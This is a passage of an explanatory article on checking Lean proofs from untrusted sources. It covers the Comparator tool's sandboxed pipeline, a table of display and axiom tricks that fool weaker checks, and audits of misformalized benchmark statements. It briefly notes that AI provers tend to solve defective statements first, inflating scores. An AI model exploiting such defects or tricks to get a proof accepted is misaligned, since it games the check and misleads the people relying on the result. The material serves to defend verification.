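Lean's developers built Comparator to withstand both problems. It originated in the AIMO competitions, where AI models solve mathematical problems. The organizer writes `Challenge.lean`, which contains the theorem with a `sorry`, and the solver writes `Solution.lean`, which contains the same theorem with a proof. A settings file names the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

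1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits the files that the build can change.
2. A program called lean4export, also in a sandbox, writes the compiled challenge out as plain data.
3. Both steps happen again for the solution.
4. Comparator checks that every declaration behind the challenge's statement is the same in the solution, along with the basic ones that have a special meaning to the kernel.
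5. It checks that the proof uses only the allowed axioms.
6. It passes the whole solution, imports included, to Lean's kernel, and to a separately written kernel called nanoda if the organizer asks for that.

Comparator reads only the data that lean4export wrote and never loads the submission's compiled `.olean` files, because a malicious one could make it report success. In October 2025, in a thread that Rute started, Comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, explained that these files contain memory addresses, which Lean follows without checking them. A specially made file might therefore take control of any program that loads it.

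An attacker who fully controls lean4export can send Comparator any data, but can't get a fake proof accepted. Comparator rejects the data unless it contains the reference statement and a proof of it that the kernel accepts.

Exporting a proof before checking it has already been useful. In January 2026, Lean users discussed a false proof that used a malformed number and that neither lean4checker nor SafeVerify caught. An `.olean` file can represent the malformed number, but lean4export writes it as the ordinary number 4294967296, so the exported proof fails the check.

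Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and at least one of the kernels in use is correct. The organizer also must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution's code could have rewritten the challenge to state an easier theorem.

Step 4 is strict. In the October thread, Joseph Myers asked whether Comparator would accept two statements that unfold to the same thing but have different terms, and Böving said that it compares the terms exactly. An honest solver can fail this step, for example if an extra import makes Lean reach the usual addition by another route. A fixed file between the submission and the challenge can handle such differences. It restates the theorem exactly as the challenge does and gives the submitted theorem as the proof, so the kernel only has to check that the two statements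 unfold to the same thing.

The main drawback is speed. Böving said that Comparator rechecks Mathlib as well as the solution, and that one recent proof took 20 seconds on a single processor core. Kevin Buzzard had feared it would take an hour. Böving guessed that a check would need to take a second or less to be used in training an AI model. Rute thought that people would build a faster, less secure version. Voss asked that any such version have a different name, so that nobody could claim to have passed Comparator after a lighter check. Axiom Math, which offers a faster check, advises people with untrusted code to use slower tools as well.

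Like SafeVerify, Comparator lets a challenge leave definitions open. The organizer has to list each one, so a solution to the `double` problem could not also replace `Correct`. An open definition can still invite a useless answer. Reservoir gives this challenge:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The organizer wants the solver to answer `True` or `False`, but a solver can answer `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator will accept this, so a person or another program has to look at the answer.

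### Stating the theorem first

Before Comparator existed, Carneiro suggested a simpler design in the thread where Rute had called for an official checker. Lean isn't good at handling two separately built collections of definitions, he said, and it would be easier if the proof built on the statement. The trusted party gives the statement a name:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := ...
```

The submission imports that file and continues from there:

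```
theorem rh_proof : RiemannHypothesis := ...
```

A submission can't change a definition in a file it imports, whatever notation or instances it adds, because Lean has already elaborated the definition into a term. All that remains is to check that `rh_proof` has the type `RiemannHypothesis`, which the kernel can do. The solver can also prove the written-out statement without using the name `RiemannHypothesis`, because the kernel can unfold the definition and check that the two match.

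Carneiro preferred this to a reference theorem that ends in `sorry`, since a solver who builds on such a theorem could "prove" it by citing it. But Rute objected that people don't usually state homework problems or AI benchmarks as a single named proposition. It is also awkward when the solver has to supply a definition. If the task is to find a number above 37, the trusted party has to bundle the number and its proof into one type:

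```
def Challenge : Type := { n : Nat // 37 < n }

def answer : Challenge := ⟨38, by decide⟩
```

The first line describes numbers n that come with a proof of `37 < n`, and the second provides such a number with its proof. This works for a single number but gets clumsy for a program with several functions and specifications. Carneiro admitted that the method handles universe levels badly. A definition that works at every level can't go into such a bundle.

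### Which check catches which trick?

In the table, "kernel recheck" means running the proof through the kernel again with lean4checker, and "axiom list" means `#print axioms`. "Full printing" means displaying the theorem with `pp.all` from a separate file, and a "yes" in that column means that a reader who knows what to look for can spot the trick in the output. The last column covers Comparator's whole procedure with a correct reference statement. In the two rows for HOL Light and Rocq, it instead shows what a comparison of terms would find.

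| Trick | Kernel recheck | Axiom list | Full printing | Reference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation that gives `=` or `<` a new meaning | no | no | yes | yes |
| Printing rule written in code | no | no | no | yes |
| `theorem` command that records `True` instead | no | no | yes | yes |
| Familiar name in a new namespace (`NumberTheory.Prime`) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Assumption added through a section variable | no | no | yes | yes |
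| Misspelled type that becomes an argument | no | no | yes | yes |
| Instance that makes `+` multiply | no | no | yes | yes |
| Types hidden by HOL Light, or coercions hidden by Rocq | no | no | yes | yes |
| Variable named `!y. y` in HOL Light | no | no | no | yes |
| `Νat` spelled with a Greek letter | no | no | no | yes |
| Control characters in a comment | no | no | yes | yes |
| Altered definition under an unchanged name (`year`, or a fake Mathlib) | no | no | no | yes |
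| Theorem that Lean never recorded | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Added axiom | no | yes | no | yes |
| False axiom used only by compiled code | no | in part | no | yes |
| Theorem inserted without the kernel's approval | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bug in the kernel | only with a different kernel | no | no | only with a second kernel |
| Subtraction of natural numbers where the author meant integers | no | no | yes | only if the reference uses integers |

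Full printing exposes ten of the eighteen tricks, but only to a person who reads the output carefully. Kernel rechecking does poorly because most of the tricks use valid proofs. A checker needs to combine several tests, because the added axiom and the inserted theorem each pass the test that catches the other.

### Someone has to write the reference

These checks assume that a reference statement exists and that its author isn't trying to mislead the reader. Lean's public leaderboard for AI models, the one with the starter problem 2 + 2 = 4, meets both conditions. People review each proposed problem before it joins the benchmark. A solution must pass Comparator to count, but its proof doesn't have to be readable.

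Reservoir's *lean-eval* describes how solvers submit their work. They write `Submission.lean` and any helper files, and leave four other files alone:

- `Challenge.lean`, which has the official statement;
- `Solution.lean`, a fixed bridge that points Comparator to the submitted theorem;
- `config.json`, which has Comparator's settings;
- `lakefile.toml`, which controls how Lean builds the project and which libraries it uses.

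The last two are as important as the statement, because someone who could edit them could allow an extra axiom or substitute a different copy of Mathlib.

Famous open problems don't yet have an equivalent. In December 2025 Rute called for challenge files that cover many of them and import only Mathlib, so that claimants and skeptics could work from the same target. Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and which would either accept it or report the first error. But many open problems involve objects that Mathlib doesn't define. According to Joseph Myers, Formal Conjectures, a collection of such problems from Google DeepMind, had over 4,000 lines of Lean waiting to move into Mathlib. Timothy Chow considered famous problems the easier case. He thought it was much harder for an ordinary referee to make sure that a Lean theorem matches a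 lemma in a preprint, even when the author is cooperative.

For most submissions, nobody has written a reference beforehand. Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* describes a checker that works without one but can't guarantee soundness, and recommends tools that compare a challenge with a solution for critical proofs. Rute hoped that a program could extract a short challenge file from a long AI-generated proof, so that a person need only read the statement and its definitions. Böving thought this would be an easy trap if the proof came from an untrusted source. Rute's other suggestion is safer if the theorem is simple to state. The reader writes the statement herself, without looking at the submission, and uses the submitted theorem to prove it, as Commelin advised for the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator can then check the result against her file.

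Rute expected many challenge files to contain mistakes, and a proof that matches a mistaken statement proves the wrong thing. Anyone relying on the result therefore has to read the challenge, even if someone else wrote it. It may be only a page long, and if people the reader trusts wrote it and its imports, nothing in the submission can change what it means. The reader doesn't have that assurance if the person claiming the proof also wrote the challenge. That person could put `Νat` or a new `Prime` in both files and truthfully say that the proof passed Comparator.

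## How does a misrepresented theorem differ from a misformalized one?

A misrepresented theorem is displayed in a way that suggests a different statement from the one the kernel checked. A misformalized theorem is displayed accurately, but its statement doesn't match the informal claim. A challenge file can therefore be wrong even when its author is honest and every symbol on the screen has its usual meaning. In the thread that Rute started about unsolved problems, Violeta Hernández separated proofs that trick the compiler from cases where "the theorem statement being claimed isn't even the correct one". Her second group contains both errors.

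### One problem with both errors

The miniF2F benchmark includes a school problem about cube roots: if ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 for a real number r, show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, proved that its Lean version was false. Four objects are involved:

| Object | In this problem |
|---|---|
| Informal claim | if ∛r + 1/∛r = 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 |
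| Source text | an assumption `r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3` and a conclusion `r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778` |
| Term | Mathlib's power function, applied to r and the real number 1/3, and so on |
| Display | the same as the source, but without `: ℝ` in the exponents |

The first error lies between the claim and the term. In school, the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib defines real powers so that they fit with complex numbers, and for a negative r its value of r^(1/3) is half the cube root of −r. So (−8)^(1/3) is 1. Write s for the cube root of −r. For negative r, the assumption becomes

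s/2 + 2/s = 3, or s² − 6s + 4 = 0, which gives s = 3 ± √5.

Both solutions are positive, so r = −s³ is negative and satisfies the assumption. But then r³ + 1/r³ is also negative, so it can't be 5778.

The second error is a mismatch between the term and the display. If a reader types `r ^ (1 / 3)` into a new file, Lean should treat the exponent as a natural number, so 1/3 rounds down to 0. Since r⁰ is 1, the assumption becomes 1 + 1 = 3, which can never hold. The display therefore parses as a trivially true theorem, whereas the claim is true but takes some work to prove, and the term is false.

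The two errors need different repairs. Turning on `pp.numericTypes` corrects the display without changing the theorem. Fixing the formalization requires changing the theorem, for example by assuming that r isn't negative. Ospanov and his coauthors instead defined a root function that works the way roots do in school.

A reader can usually tell a misrepresented theorem from a misformalized one by typing the displayed statement into a clean file that imports only a trusted library. If Lean builds a different term from the one it proved, the display was misleading, as with Rute's `1 + 0 = 0`. If Lean builds the same term and it still isn't what the reader wanted, the theorem is misformalized.

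### Borderline cases

Lean can prove `x / 0 = 0` for every real x. The display is accurate, though it may look wrong to a mathematician, because typing the displayed statement into a clean file gives the same term. The `/` is the library's ordinary division, which returns 0 when the denominator is 0. It makes sense to judge a display by what it means to someone who knows the library's conventions, even though a newcomer can misread it, because otherwise every theorem containing a fraction would count as misrepresented.

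The convention also makes it harder to decide what a faithful translation is. A problem from the 1990 AIME, an American school competition, asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0,

which is 13. The original Lean version assumed that none of the denominators is zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed those assumptions because the contestants hadn't received them. One could argue the opposite, since anyone who writes a fraction on paper takes for granted that its denominator isn't zero. Without the assumptions, a prover has to consider three extra cases, in which Lean counts one of the fractions as 0. When x² − 10x is 29, 45 or 69, the left-hand side comes to −1/80, 7/48 or 1/15. None of these is zero, so 13 is still the only positive solution. With other numbers, the convention could have added a solution that no contestant would accept.

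A definition can have a reasonable name and a subtly wrong body. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau, Mercuri and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of problems stated in Lean and the mistakes that people have corrected in it. One definition, `HasOddCoeffs`, was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Its body required `f.coeff i` to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, the coefficients beyond a polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the degree.

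A faulty definition of `HasOddCoeffs` differs from shadowing `Prime` with "greater than 1". In a clean file, `Prime` refers to the library's definition, while `HasOddCoeffs` gives an error because the library has no such name. The reader therefore has to look up the definition of `HasOddCoeffs`, and Lean displays it accurately, so the fault is in the formalization. The file would not show whether someone wrote the faulty definition on purpose.

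A missing hypothesis is easier to classify, because the display doesn't contain it, but it is harder to decide whether the omission matters. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) discuss a linear algebra exercise about a map T from a finite-dimensional space V, which asks for a subspace that meets the null space of T only at 0 and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", a hypothesis they call essential. But the axiom of choice, which Lean's library includes, gives every subspace a complement, so the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions, and the Lean version implies the original exercise.

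Sometimes the published theorem lacks a necessary hypothesis. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand. One theorem bounds a quantity between 0 and 1 by a multiple of log ℓ. The paper doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails, so the translators added the assumption that ℓ is at least 2. Their statement differs from the printed theorem to match what its authors meant. When the intended meaning wasn't clear, they asked the authors.

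An odd convention can also be harmless in a particular theorem. A number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it. The definition in Formal Conjectures counts 0 and 1 as powerful because neither has any prime factors in Lean. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) keeps this definition for a problem about three consecutive powerful numbers. The convention can't create a false example there, because any run that starts at 0 or 1 includes 2, which isn't powerful.

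### Junk theorems

James Hanson's *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects strange consequences of such conventions, all with proofs that Lean accepts. One is that the third coordinate of a rational number is a bijection, or one-to-one correspondence. Lean stores a rational number as a numerator, a denominator, a proof that the denominator isn't 0, and a proof that the fraction is in lowest terms. "Not" in Lean means "implies False", so the third coordinate is a function that turns any proof that the denominator is 0 into a proof of `False`. There are no proofs of either kind, and a function from one empty collection to another is trivially a bijection.

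Another theorem gives the value of the Riemann zeta function at 1, where the function is undefined. Because division by zero gives 0 in Mathlib, its version of the function has a value there, (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Trying to avoid one junk theorem can also create another. Mathlib has a second subtraction for natural numbers that returns "no result" for 2 − 3 instead of 0. Lean stores "no result" the same way as the infinite element of the extended natural numbers, so it can prove that 2 − 3 is infinity.

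The usual reply is that these theorems do no harm, because they are true of the functions as the library defines them and don't lead to a contradiction. Hanson writes that the division convention seems to be considered best practice. Library theorems that need a nonzero denominator include that as an assumption, and careful definitions avoid the odd values. Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, for example, excludes the point 1. If it didn't, and the library's zeta function had the value 0 there, the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to the mathematics.

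The reply is convincing for people who work inside the library, but less so for someone who translates a claim from outside, as the cube-root problem shows. Hanson attributes most of his examples to particular definitions in Mathlib, one to the way type theory treats propositions, and two to Lean's own design. One of those two is more serious because it derives a contradiction from an extra axiom and trust in Lean's compiler. The other examples are curiosities unless someone presents them as ordinary mathematics.

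### Why a program can settle only one of the two questions

A program can check a displayed theorem against its term by parsing the text in a clean session. An informal claim has no term to compare, so Pollack left it to people to judge whether a formal statement matches the informal one.

Programs can still find evidence of misformalization. If a claim is known to be true and a prover refutes its formal version, the formal version is wrong. For an open problem, a refutation could be a discovery, so someone has to examine it. Firsching and colleagues regularly run automated provers on their statements and report that most of the results expose misformalizations. They also attach small test theorems to new definitions, and their collection has 2,144 of these. A test that some ordinary polynomial satisfies `HasOddCoeffs` would have exposed that mistake immediately.

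Language models can compare a formal statement with the English original, but their verdicts have been unreliable. Ospanov and his coauthors examined translations of the test half of miniF2F by a model called Herald. An automated judge translated the results back into English and compared them with the originals. When Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem, the judge approved 97.5% of the translations and human experts approved 62.7%. When Herald had one attempt, the judge approved 49.6% and the experts 55.3%.

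More recent models have done better as auditors. Browning's team spent ten months writing and reviewing its 50 statements, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations and missing assumptions in 7 of the published papers. People checked each finding before changing anything. By October 2, 2026, the Lean leaderboard had accepted proofs of 40 of the corrected statements. A proof shows that the formal statement is true, but the statement may still be weaker than the theorem in the paper.

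### How common is misformalization?

These are the main recent counts:

| Collection | Size | What people found |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 problems | over 300 Lean statements to correct; 16 were unprovable, 88 simplified and 81 excessively simplified |
| Thirteen versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F | about 10,000 problems | 398 defects with a machine-checked certificate |
| Sample from Formal Conjectures | 100 statements | 14 unfaithful: 4 unprovable, 3 too weak, 7 slightly different but at least as hard |
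| *Annals* theorems | 50 statements | 11 mistakes after human review |

The rows can't be compared as error rates. For the second row, Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted 4,833 findings, but many are warnings about risky patterns such as an unguarded division, and the same problem can appear in several versions of a benchmark. The 398 are more certain because Lean could confirm the fault, for example that the statement was false or that its assumptions could never hold. One benchmark problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence. Every sequence trivially has period 0, so the assumption was impossible and any conclusion followed from it.

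Formal Conjectures had 7,559 statements when Firsching and his coauthors wrote, and contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations. Of these, 140 were errors such as a wrong quantifier or an omitted hypothesis. Firsching and his coauthors call these "misrepresentation", but they mean a bad translation, not a misleading display. Another 103 came from the way Lean represents types and operations, such as starting the natural numbers at 0, and only 16 came from errors in the informal source. Browning and colleagues, using a different count, found 511 merged fixes by October 2.

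The risk of misformalization also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences, where the risk is relatively low because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations. Research papers are harder to translate. Browning's team found that "solution" of a differential equation, or "Fourier transform", can have several meanings, and that authors don't always specify which one they mean.

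Defective statements can distort the scores of AI provers, because an unprovable statement lowers a score and an oversimplified one raises it. On the 81 excessively simplified miniF2F problems, the model Goedel-V2 proved 73 of the original statements and 55 of the corrected ones. An older DeepSeek model proved 47 of the originals and 17 of the corrected versions.

### Erdős problems that became too easy

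The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that are now popular targets for AI systems. Several of the formal versions were much easier than the problems he intended.

Problem 1054 defines a whole number f(n) for each n and asks whether f(n)/n has an infinite upper limit, meaning that it exceeds any given bound infinitely often. The Lean version had a closing bracket in the wrong place:

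```
limsup (fun n => f n / n = ⊤)      -- as first written
limsup (fun n => f n / n) = ⊤      -- corrected
```

These lines are simplified, and `⊤` stands for infinity. The question in the first line is whether f(n)/n *equals* infinity for infinitely many n. The answer is trivially no, because a whole number divided by a positive n is never infinite.

For problem 728, the fault was in the informal text. Given positive numbers ε and C, it asked for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that

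a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, and a + b > n + C log n.

If ε is less than 1, a solver can set b = n. Both products are then a! · n!, so the first condition holds for any a, and a large enough a meets the others. The corrected version also puts an upper limit on a + b, so a solver can't make a arbitrarily large.

In problem 944, which asks whether certain graphs exist, the author declared the set of vertices as a section variable. The formal statement was therefore accidentally about every possible set of vertices, including a set with one member, which has only one graph. `#check` would have listed the variable.

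A proof of a flawed formal statement can still establish the intended result. Boris Alexeev used the AI prover Aristotle on Erdős problem 124, whose formal statement had an unintended extra hypothesis. The proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proved the intended version. Attempts to formalize problem 978 led the maintainer of the Erdős problems website to add several conditions to the informal question.

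### Which error is easier to exploit?

Once checkers routinely compare submissions with a reference statement, misformalization is easier to exploit than misrepresentation. A misleading display doesn't affect Comparator, but Comparator will accept a valid proof of a misformalized reference statement.

An untrusted author can look for existing defects in formal statements. In the audited sample from Formal Conjectures, three statements out of 100 were weaker than intended. Four others were unprovable as stated, and where such a statement is false, someone could prove its negation and claim to have disproved the conjecture. The submission itself would contain nothing dishonest. Known defects can also remain available, because the project fixes them only in the next version and never in a published snapshot. An AI model that tries thousands of statements will tend to solve the defective ones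 first, even if nobody intends to deceive.

Mistakes in a reference formalization can also spread when others reuse it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) takes 50 of its 68 conjectures from Formal Conjectures, so an uncorrected mistake in any of those 50 would carry over to the benchmark. But reuse also gives more people a reason to read the statement.

Leaving a blank for the answer can also let a solver change what the statement means. Suppose the reference asks solvers to complete `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`. Lean infers the type of the equation from both sides, so a solver can enter the rational number 1 or the natural number 0, and both are correct. Formal Conjectures avoids this by fixing the type of the answer in advance.

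There is less room for these problems when the reference statement is famous and older than the proof. Firsching and his coauthors report that a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomial maps, was confirmed using statements that were already in the collection and so could not have been tailored to the proof. They also examine any claimed solution of an open problem by hand, in case it exploits a defect. For its announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, OpenAI used the collection's statement and changed only the imports, attributes, namespace and notation. Such changes can alter a statement's meaning, so a reader should still compare the terms.

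An ordinary lemma in a preprint usually has no independent reference to check it against. A dishonest author could leave out a case or add a convenient assumption, display everything accurately, and call it an oversight if a referee noticed.
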